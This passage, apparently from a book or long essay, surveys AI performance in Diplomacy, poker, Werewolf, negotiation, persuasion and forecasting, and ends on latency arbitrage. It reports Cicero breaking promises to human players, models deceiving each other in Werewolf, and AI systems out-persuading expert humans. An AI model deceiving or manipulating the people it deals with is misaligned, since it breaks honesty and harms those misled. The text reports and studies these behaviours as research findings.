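Researchers at Facebook began with "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, entirely by self-play, without records of human games. A player may command up to 17 units with about 26 valid orders each, so a turn often offers more than 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. DORA's neural network proposes a small number of promising combinations, and the program approximates an equilibrium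 among them by regret minimization.

In a two-player version, France against Austria on the full map, DORA beat top players even though they could practice against it as often as they liked before the 26 scored games. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side to play. But like the Go programs, DORA was still easy to exploit, and an attacker trained against a fixed copy won 90.5% of its games.

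Extra calculation during play reduced this weakness slightly. The attacker's win rate fell to 85.8% when DORA also tried variations on the orders it was already considering. In a test with an earlier model, a player with this extra search scored 59% against the same model without it. Searching among random legal orders instead gave no benefit, with a score of 48%.

The results were different in the seven-player game. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an older program that had learned from human games, scored 11%, which is below an equal share of about 14%. But one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. DORA played very well among its own copies but poorly among players with human habits. Even when two versions of DORA differed only in the random numbers used in training, each scored less than 8% among six copies of the other.

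Ann, Bob and Carol had the same problem with their coins when they followed different equilibria. In Diplomacy, two allies may be able to capture a province if either one moves in and the other supports the move. During training, copies of DORA can settle on one convention for who moves, while people have settled on the opposite one. A player who joins either group from the other will keep choosing wrongly.

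Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program that started from human games and improved by self-play. It scored 36.3% in games with six SearchBots. To get this result, they stopped the training early and froze the part of the program that proposes orders, so that it kept suggesting humanlike moves. Past a certain point, more training made the program a worse partner for players with human habits.

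### Keeping a program close to human play

Diplodocus, a later program for the game without talking, can train for longer because its planning includes a penalty for departing from human play. In Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, a neural network first learns to imitate people from records of their games. The planner then assumes that each player maximizes

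expected score − *λ* × (distance from the human strategy),

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In this model, the probability of an action is proportional to the probability that a person would choose it, multiplied by e<sup>*Q*/*λ*</sup>, where *Q* is the action's expected score.

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, even though B scores two percentage points higher. The model chooses B 12% of the time with *λ* at 0.1, 45% of the time at 0.01, and almost always at 0.001. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a mixture of *λ* values, so it expects roughly human play, with some players following habit and others looking harder for the best move. It chooses its own orders with a very small *λ*, which leaves it almost free to pick its best reply.

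Bakhtin and colleagues compared several programs at successive stages of training, using the same search method during play. Programs trained without the penalty became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, including one that had started from human games. They also scored far lower in games with six humanlike programs. Diplodocus improved its score considerably and kept predicting human moves well. The comparison is direct evidence about compute because the amount of training varied within each program. Extra training helped when the penalty kept a program close to human customs, but otherwise moved it away from them.

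People then played 200 games without talking, each with one program and six humans who did not know which player was the program. Four programs each played 50 of these games. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and DORA averaged 13%. A program trained only to beat an imitation of human players averaged 23%, which is within the margin of error of Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not prove Diplodocus is better than the best people. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

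### Cicero

Cicero also converses with other players in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, explains why the program does not rely on self-play alone. According to the paper, in games that involve cooperation, self-play may fail with people "even with infinite compute and model capacity", because the program may learn customs that people do not share.

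For every message, Cicero goes through four steps:

1. It predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far. The predictions start from what people usually did after similar conversations and shift toward what would benefit the player concerned.
2. It picks its own orders, along with orders for its partner that would help Cicero and that the partner might plausibly accept.
3. A language model turns this plan into a message. The model has 2.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games.
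4. Filters discard messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or give away too much to an enemy.

The forecast in the first step also accounts for lies by considering whether the sender would gain by breaking a promise. Cicero does not try to decide whether the message itself is honest. In one position Cicero, playing France, had offered England a truce. If England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw its fleet, and pulled back too. If England answered that it could not trust France, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its armies on the coast.

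Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 opponents who had not been told that they were playing against a program. It averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%. The 14.3% that an average player would score is a better comparison, because the six opponents in each game split the rest of the score, so a high average for Cicero necessarily lowers theirs. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five.

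That is a strong result for a program that had to cooperate to win. We can't infer from it what more computing would have added, since Cicero played with one design throughout. The negotiation periods also lasted only five minutes, which left people little time for elaborate schemes or for noticing the program's odd messages. Cicero evaluates a message only in relation to the current turn's orders and does not account for how it might affect an alliance later.

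### How much the talking contributed

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much of Cicero's success came from talking. They first ran 180 games among seven copies of the program, only three of which could send messages. Those three used ordinary English in some games, only messages about moves in others, and random messages from old games in the rest. The best form of communication gained a player 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

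The next 24 games each had two to four people, with Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them, but it held 99 of the 168 seats. If Cicero and the people had been equally good, Cicero would have won about 14 games on average, with about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. Its advantage varied by country. Playing Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centers and people with 1.0, but playing Italy, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people 3.9.

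To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked human players to enter their planned moves before each round of talks. They counted an attempt as successful if the listener then made a move that the speaker had suggested and the listener had not originally planned. Cicero and the human players made suggestions of this kind in about 8% of their messages.

| Speaker | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
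|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when they talked to other people. Cicero was also hard to persuade, which may be one reason talking made so little difference in games among its copies.

Some of Cicero's failures to persuade these players may reflect distrust of a machine rather than weaknesses in its language. Unlike players in the 2022 league, who had not been warned, they knew that programs were taking part, and they became good at spotting them. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of other people's, although Cicero broke its promises to people about half as often as they broke promises to one another. The promise-breaking rates are rough, because only about half of the broken promises flagged by the researchers' software were real. By their own account, the players also lied more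 to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it and 2% of those to other people.

Cicero's record is better evidence that a program can predict people's moves and plan around them than that it can persuade people. The 2024 study varied Cicero's ability to communicate but not its computing power.

### Language models at the poker table

A separate planner determined what Cicero's language model said, and the model was trained specifically on Diplomacy. General language models have no such help unless someone builds it. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they play two-player no-limit hold'em on their own against GTO Wizard AI, a program that computes an approximate equilibrium during play. The researchers work for the company that makes the program and offers training tools to poker players.

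Each model played 5,000 hands from a written description of the game, without a calculator or other tools. The table shows the results, adjusted for luck and converted to thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit used earlier for Libratus.

| Player | Result | Cost of 5,000 hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 ± 30 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −178 ± 37 | $1,915 |
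| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −182 ± 39 | $288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 | $323 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 | $72 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 ± 151 | $612 |
| Folding every hand | −646 ± 33 | None |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 | $403 |

The two rows for GPT-5.3 are the closest thing here to a test of compute. At the higher setting, the model reasoned for longer before each action, which multiplied the running time by 3.5 and the cost by 3.6. It lost 22 less per hand, but the margin of error on that difference is about 49, so the extra reasoning may have helped a little, a fair amount or not at all. Clearly detecting a difference of 22 would take about twenty times as many hands.

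Model quality made a much larger difference. GPT-4 would have lost less by folding every hand, and 33 months later GPT-5.3 lost less than an eighth as much as GPT-4 had. The newer models had more training and better methods, and they reasoned before answering, so the improvement cannot be attributed to compute alone. Spending also did not predict success across companies. Grok 4 cost about twice as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6 and did hardly better than folding every hand.

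Provost and colleagues correctly describe all the models as far below their program, GTO Wizard AI, but GPT-5.3's loss by 160 to a near-perfect player is no longer a beginner's result. In 2022 GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, by 194 ± 41. GPT-5.3 therefore did about as well against it as a specialized program had, unless GTO Wizard AI has improved a good deal since. Libratus beat its four professionals by 147, but we cannot rank GPT-5.3 against those professionals because the opponents differ.

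However, a result against this opponent can hide large weaknesses. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to the player it faces, so it wins only what a mistake loses against equilibrium play. When the other side has raised before the shared cards appear, GPT-5.3 raises again only with its best hands and calls with almost all the others. An opponent who noticed this could fold most hands to the second raise, just as Bob could fold to every bet if Ann never bluffed. Provost and colleagues think the models work out the best action for the hand they hold without accounting for how their play looks across all the hands they might hold. GPT-5.3 also misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit.

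These figures describe models available in March 2026. Models have improved quickly since GPT-4, so the figures will probably soon be out of date. GTO Wizard now keeps a ranking, the *AI Poker Leaderboard*, which it updates every hour.

Other contests match language models only with one another. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands of no-limit hold'em at ten-seat tables, and GPT-5.2 earned the highest rating. The rating measures only how the models did against each other, so it may not reveal faults they all share. It is also hard to compare with the two-player results, because a model at a ten-seat table can profit from the weakest players without outplaying the strongest.

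### Game Arena and Werewolf

Game Arena, a public platform launched by Google DeepMind and Kaggle where AI models play games against each other, added poker and the party game Werewolf in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), written by a Google DeepMind product manager, describes the poker event as a knockout in two-player no-limit hold'em among the top eight models on the platform's poker leaderboard, with the final on February 4. Because the models played only each other, the event could rank them but not measure how the winner compares with human players.

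Werewolf is closer to negotiation because the models play it entirely by talking. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the rest are villagers who try to identify them and vote them out. The werewolves know who they are and pretend to be villagers. Each model plays both roles, so it must both deceive and detect deception. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places when Kelly wrote. He credits them with noticing when players' votes contradicted their claims and using this to persuade the other villagers. Google makes both models, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

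In a game of Werewolf with eight players and two werewolves, a villager has only 21 possible pairs of werewolves to consider, far fewer than the hands an opponent could hold in poker. A computer can list all 21 instantly, but it is harder to judge how much more likely one pair has become because somebody sounded too eager to accuse a neighbor. The rules don't specify those odds, so a model has to estimate them from what it has learned about how people, or other models, talk when they lie. With more computation, the model can combine these estimates better, but it still needs that knowledge to make them.

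Game Arena compares different models, so a model's rank reflects everything that went into building it. Its opponents are also models, which may lie differently from people, so a villager that learns to catch their lies might not get better at catching a human's.

### Bargaining by instruction

The largest experiment on bargaining between language models, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), varied the agents' instructions. People in an international competition wrote these instructions and revised them over several attempts. The organizers then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents, in several scenarios, and compared the outcomes with theories about how people negotiate. They concluded that those theories still apply to AI agents but need additions for cases where both sides are machines.

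Because the contestants competed by rewriting instructions, the results are mainly about what an agent should do and say. Changing the instructions can matter a great deal even when computing power stays the same. In the sale of Ann's painting, for example, two agents told to state their true values and split the difference would complete every worthwhile sale, while two told to get the best price would miss some. Better instructions for Ann alone might raise her share, but part of her gain would come from Bob, and some sales might fail.

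When contestants compete by writing instructions for their agents, an approach that works against this month's agents may fail once the other contestants have read about it. This makes it hard to judge how well an agent bargains in general, because general-sum games have no fixed standard like exploitability in two-player poker.

A direct test of compute would keep the model, the instructions and the secret values the same and change only how long one agent may reason before it replies. It would have to report both the agent's share and the two sides' total gain, because longer reasoning could raise the first and lower the second. The poker comparison suggests that such a test would need many negotiations. Five thousand hands were not enough to distinguish two settings of the same model, even with a method for removing luck, and bargaining outcomes also depend on luck because the secret values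 determine how much there is to gain.

### Persuading people

The strongest recent evidence that AI can influence people comes from persuasion experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. The AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters from the world championships.

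The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even though the experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practiced live for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000. This is a much stronger result than Cicero's, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Diplomacy players know that the speaker wants to win at their expense, and they can lose the game by believing a false promise. People discussing an issue in an experiment risk much less by changing their minds.

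Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage to the amount of information that the AI could supply quickly. After coaching, the experts tied with an AI that had to answer at human speed and in messages of human length. Because the tie needed both the coaching and the limits on the AI, we can't tell how much each contributed. The limits reduced how much the AI could say, but a program that has to wait before it answers can still calculate as much about each reply. Faster machines helped here by supplying more information in less time, so the result is not evidence that longer planning makes an argument more convincing.

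Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarizes large-scale studies from 2025 in which the factual richness of a model's answers affected persuasion more than the model's scale did. Larger models take more computing to train and run, so scale is the closest these persuasion studies come to a measure of compute. The same studies found that tailoring the message to the listener helped only a little, but a 2024 study found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones.

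If tailoring does add little, a machine can succeed on average at persuading people by quickly producing relevant facts, without being able to predict which of them will change their minds. Its success with thousands of strangers would therefore not show whether it could persuade a particular minister or general who has secret information and a reason to resist.

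## Forecasting real events and human choices

Predicting a minister's decision is easier to score than changing the minister's mind. Forecasting platforms ask people, and increasingly AI programs, to estimate the probability of an event, then compare their forecasts with the outcome. By the summer of 2026, the best programs forecast about as well as the best people. How much further the programs can improve depends on how predictable the events are and on whether the programs are limited by computation or by information.

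### The best possible score

The Brier score is forecasters' name for the average squared error, the measure used earlier for the bank-run forecasts. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. A forecaster who gives it a probability *p* can expect a score of

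0.7(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + 0.3*p*<sup>2</sup> = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)<sup>2</sup>.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best forecast is 0.7, with an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A forecast of 50%, made with no knowledge of the event, scores 0.25, so knowing the exact odds improves the score by only 0.04. A forecast that is off by ten percentage points scores just 0.01 worse than the best one.

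Better calculation can shrink only the second term, the distance between the forecast and the odds. To get below 0.21, a forecaster needs more information. Suppose a cabinet is deciding whether to approve a treaty, and a government source reveals whether the finance minister supports it. There is a 50% chance that the minister does. Approval has a 90% chance with the minister's support and a 50% chance without it. The average chance is still 70%, but the expected score falls to ½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.17. Learning the minister's position improves the score by 0.04, as much as replacing a 50% forecast with the correct 70%.

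Differences this small are hard to detect. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%, they have to answer about 340 questions before the better forecaster's expected lead reaches two standard errors, and few of the contests below include that many.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a low Brier score alone doesn't show how much a forecaster knows about each question. If only one event in ten happens, someone who says 10% every time will score 0.09.

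### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run tournaments for AI programs, or bots, since 2024. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

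The head-to-head score uses logarithms instead of squares. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. A negative score means the Pros did better. The third column of the table shows what the typical difference in probability would be if every question were yes-or-no.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the Pros' | Statistically significant win for the Pros |
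|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | No |

These percentages are relative. Where the Pros said 70%, a typical bot team would have said about 57% in the second quarter of 2025 and 69% in the spring of 2026.

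The 95% interval for the spring score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. With results this variable, establishing a difference of 1.25 points would take about 800 questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) also found no significant change between spring and summer.

People kept more of a lead over the bots in the individual rankings than in the team scores. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. By the summer only four did, although Pros still held six of the top ten places.

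In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. The near-tie does not prove that this date was too late, because the projection was based on models answering a standard prompt, while the tournaments include bots with elaborate research systems.

Leaked answers have spoiled many tests of AI forecasting, because a model can appear to predict an event that its training data already described. Metaculus avoids this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. It also hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

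### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also uses questions about future events. This removes the risk that a model has seen the answers in training, as the research group Epoch AI notes. The benchmark compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Half of the questions are generated from databases, such as price and conflict statistics, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

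In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. These results do not establish that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

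The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. The institute needs a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later, and it admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they usually work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their reputation, but the point is sound. Metaculus's near-tie is better evidence of parity because its Pros and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

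Another problem is that systems can copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions. That price already reflects the judgment of many people, so a system can do very well by repeating it. An earlier analysis found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the market price they had seen. Of the 527 there by August 11, 442 did worse than that price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Such a strict correction could easily hide a small real advantage, but the result suggests that the best machine and the best people added little to the information already in the market price.

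### The first AI to win the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won it for the first time on September 5, 2026. Other AIs finished second and fifth, with people in third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether American states or EU countries would restrict new data centers.

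The Cup is a weaker test than the contests with Pros because the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Forecasters also earn more points the longer they are close to the answer, which favors a program that can forecast as soon as a question opens and revise its forecast at any hour.

Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. His estimate excludes the enormous sums that other companies spent training the language models his bot used.

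### What longer reasoning adds

Metaculus ran 65 simple bots with the same prompt, and many used the same news service. Some pairs differed only in how long the model reasoned. On the same 297 questions, GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 points with high reasoning effort and 6.5 at its default setting, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 8.9 and 6.2. The score measures how much better a bot did than the other bots. A gain of two or three points is roughly equivalent to raising the probability assigned to the actual outcome from 60% to between 61% and 62%.

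Both models did slightly better when they reasoned for longer, but chance could account for much of the gain. Each score has a margin of error of about three points. The older GPT-5.1 also beat GPT-5.2 by 2.7 points at the same high setting, so differences of this size are not a reliable way to tell which bot had more computing power.

Combining several bots is another way to use computing power. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams included weaker bots and did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Averaging reduces the errors that bots make independently but not the ones they share, and weak forecasters add errors of their own.

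Training can also improve a model's probabilities without giving it anything new to read. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of one model with rewards for accurate forecasts. All the copies had lower Brier scores than the original on 965 new questions, and their probabilities matched the frequencies of events more closely. Part of the change was that they gave low probabilities much more often, which helps if most of the events do not happen. Some copies generated up to seven times as much text in training as others, so their scores do not show which reward works best with a fixed amount of computing.

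Longer reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on factual questions. At its highest setting, o4-mini produced over eight times as much reasoning, but its accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 improved by 3% to 5% on one test between low and medium effort, with no further gain at high effort. These are 2025 models and they were not forecasting, but forecasts also depend on facts.

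### What more to read adds

Search has a clearer effect. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 230 events from the betting site Polymarket and had 12 models forecast each one at several past dates. All 12 got better Brier scores when they had tools to search an archive of 18.8 million news articles, read the articles and run calculations.

Comparing forecasts made on different dates helps to separate the effect of information from the effect of calculation. With the tools, the average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. (Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better.) Without the tools, the forecasts did not improve as the event approached. The models and tools were the same at every date, but more news was available later, and the largest gains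 came where models recorded more new evidence.

The study probably overstates how much search helps in general, because Ye and colleagues kept only events for which their archive held enough evidence. A replay can also leak the outcome if an article is dated too early. They filtered the articles by date before each search and screened the questions for leaks, but this is less secure against leaks than asking about events that have not happened yet. Stricter filtering leaves fewer questions, and *WorldReasoner* (2026) found that removing those whose answers might be in a model's training data left some of its comparisons very small, especially for recent models.

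Every model still did worse than the market. The best model scored 0.546 and the market scored 0.498, where lower is better. Traders may have known things that were not in the archive, or they may have judged the same evidence better.

Once a bot has access to the news, the choice of search service seems to matter little. In the spring tournament, eleven bots used the same model with different search setups, and Metaculus found no differences larger than chance could explain. The services probably returned much of the same public news.

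More computing power can give a forecaster more information, since reading takes computing, but only information that somebody has published. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that AI's main advantage over people is the volume of its research. Its author works with Preseen, a forecasting company whose program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the pope's travel plans. A human forecaster could have found the same documents but would rarely have had the time.

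AI also makes forecasts much cheaper. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one company's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At that price, a firm could forecast every supplier's deliveries each morning. In Millner and Heyen's model, good short-range forecasts were worth most to people who can keep adjusting, so the savings in time and money may matter more than a slight gain in accuracy.

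### When the answer is in a few people's heads

Metaculus gives two typical questions from its spring tournament: how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Tesla's deliveries depend on factory output, which changes gradually, and on thousands of buyers, whose separate choices largely average out, while OpenAI's filing depends on a few executives who may have already decided and have reasons to keep quiet.

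If the chance of a filing is 30% given only public information, an outsider's best expected Brier score is 0.21. An executive who knows the decision could score almost zero. Outsiders cannot match that score, however much they reason about public statements, unless the statements reveal the decision, just as Bob could not calculate the lowest price Ann would accept for her painting.

The available results fit this argument only loosely. In May 2026, AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's database questions, before any of them ranked above superforecasters on market questions. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the bot team beat the Pros by 3.5 points on 21 numeric questions but lost by 2.5 on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on nine multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Neither comparison sorts questions by whose decision determines the outcome,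 and Good Judgment points out that some "market" questions, such as whether July will be the warmest on record, are about data.

Interest-rate decisions are a purer case of human choice because a small committee makes them. Good Judgment reports that the Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's decisions since November 2024. The AI did as well as the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market put it at just over 90%, and the AI was for a time below 90%. The Fed did cut, so the superforecasters scored zero, which is a perfect score. A forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064, and such a small difference at one meeting shows very little. The Fed also tries to signal its intentions in advance, unlike a government planning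 a surprise attack.

Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if the planner acted one way or another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute around late 2025. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought in late 2026 that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. A good tournament record is therefore only partial evidence that a system can plan.

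### Family lives and choices in games

Two large studies of human behavior reached very different conclusions about how much better prediction could get.

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2020, used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth. Researchers received almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years up to the child's ninth, and tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. These included the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organizers withheld the outcomes for some families to test the predictions.

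None of the 160 teams predicted well. Even the best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variation makes the typical error about 11% smaller than predicting the average for everyone. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

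The teams had plenty of computing power and a range of modern methods, so a lack of computation is unlikely to explain their errors. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed forty of the families and traced the errors to important events that happened after the last survey available to the teams, and to other influences on the children's lives that the surveys had missed. A sample of about 4,000 families is also small for learning how 13,000 variables interact. More families and better questions might therefore make more accurate predictions possible, although a forecaster in year nine still could not foresee an accident in year twelve.

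In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected more than 90,000 choices in over 2,400 two-player games with different payoffs. Each player had two possible actions, as in Chicken, and did not learn how earlier games had turned out. A neural network trained on the choices predicted new ones better than the leading theories of strategic behavior did.

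The researchers then built a simpler model to find out what the network had learned. They found that people were worse at choosing the best reply, and at reasoning about the other player, in more complex games. Earlier theories had treated these abilities as roughly constant across games. The pattern those theories missed was in data that anyone could collect, and a flexible model could find it with enough examples.

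Part of the difference between the two studies comes from what they predicted. Zhu and colleagues predicted the share of people who would choose each action. If 60% of people choose to go straight, a forecast of 60% is exactly right for the group. For a single player, the same forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. With about 38 choices per game, chance produces an average squared error of only 0.24/38, or about 0.006, in the observed share. Averaging removes most of this unavoidable error, so a better model can show a clear advantage. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers predicted outcomes for individual families, so this error remained.

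The inputs also differed. The network received the complete payoffs, which were all the players saw. No player had a secret reason for a choice or a history with the opponent, and there were not several years in which something else could happen.

This kind of prediction could help a company that sets prices for thousands of customers. It would help much less against one rival, because the company has to predict that rival's exact choice, and the rival may do the opposite after learning of the forecast.

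### Will AI greatly outdo trained people?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

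If a trained team's probabilities are typically within ten points of the best anyone could give with the same information, a perfect forecaster with that information could improve on the team's Brier score by only about 0.01. The Fragile Families Challenge shows that unavoidable error can be very large even with rich data. In tournaments so far, AI has matched the best human forecasters without clearly passing them, which is consistent with there being little room to improve.

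But the tournament results are also consistent with AI being on its way to overtaking the Pros. In about a year, the bot team went from losing to the Pros by 20 points to nearly matching them. It then gained only one more point by the summer, and the samples are too small to tell whether it had reached a limit. Most of the questions were not about geopolitics, and those in the Cup resolved within four months, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts over several years.

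The claim that people are near the limit is harder to defend than the prediction itself. A study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters therefore had a lot of room to improve, and nobody has measured how much room the best ones still have. The limit also depends on what a forecaster has read. A program that reads every local newspaper in a country before its election may be able to forecast the result more accurately than a team that reads a few. Zhu and colleagues' results also show that experts can overlook a pattern in behavior for decades.

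Human forecasters now use AI for their own research, which makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction more likely to hold but less informative. If people using AI do as well as AI alone, the prediction holds, but part of their performance comes from the AI. A stricter test would give the same geopolitical questions to teams with only simple tools, teams with the latest AI, and the AI by itself. If the differences were as small as those in the spring tournament, the test would need close to a thousand questions to detect them.

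## Markets, war and professional poker: contests in which opponents adapt

A forecaster in a tournament does well by being accurate, but a trader, a poker player or a general has to be more accurate than a rival, who can buy the same computers. A computer that gives its first buyer a large advantage can therefore lose almost all of its value once everybody has one.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

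Suppose Ann has a standing offer on an exchange to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00 each. The price of a related futures contract jumps, and everyone watching can see that the shares are now worth £10.01. Ann tries to cancel her offer, while Bob and Carol try to buy from her before she can. The exchange handles messages in the order they arrive. If Bob's message arrives first and Carol's arrives a few millionths of a second later, Bob makes £10 and Carol makes nothing.

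Traders call this latency arbitrage. It was hard to measure because ordinary trading records leave out Carol's failed attempt and Ann's late cancellation. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used data that included them. Britain's financial regulator had used its legal powers to obtain all messages, about 2.2 billion, between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The researchers counted a race whenever at least two participants tried to act on the same price at almost the same moment and some succeeded while others failed.

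A typical share among the largest 100 had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometers. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in those shares. The average race was worth about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the yearly total is £60 million in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. Their global estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

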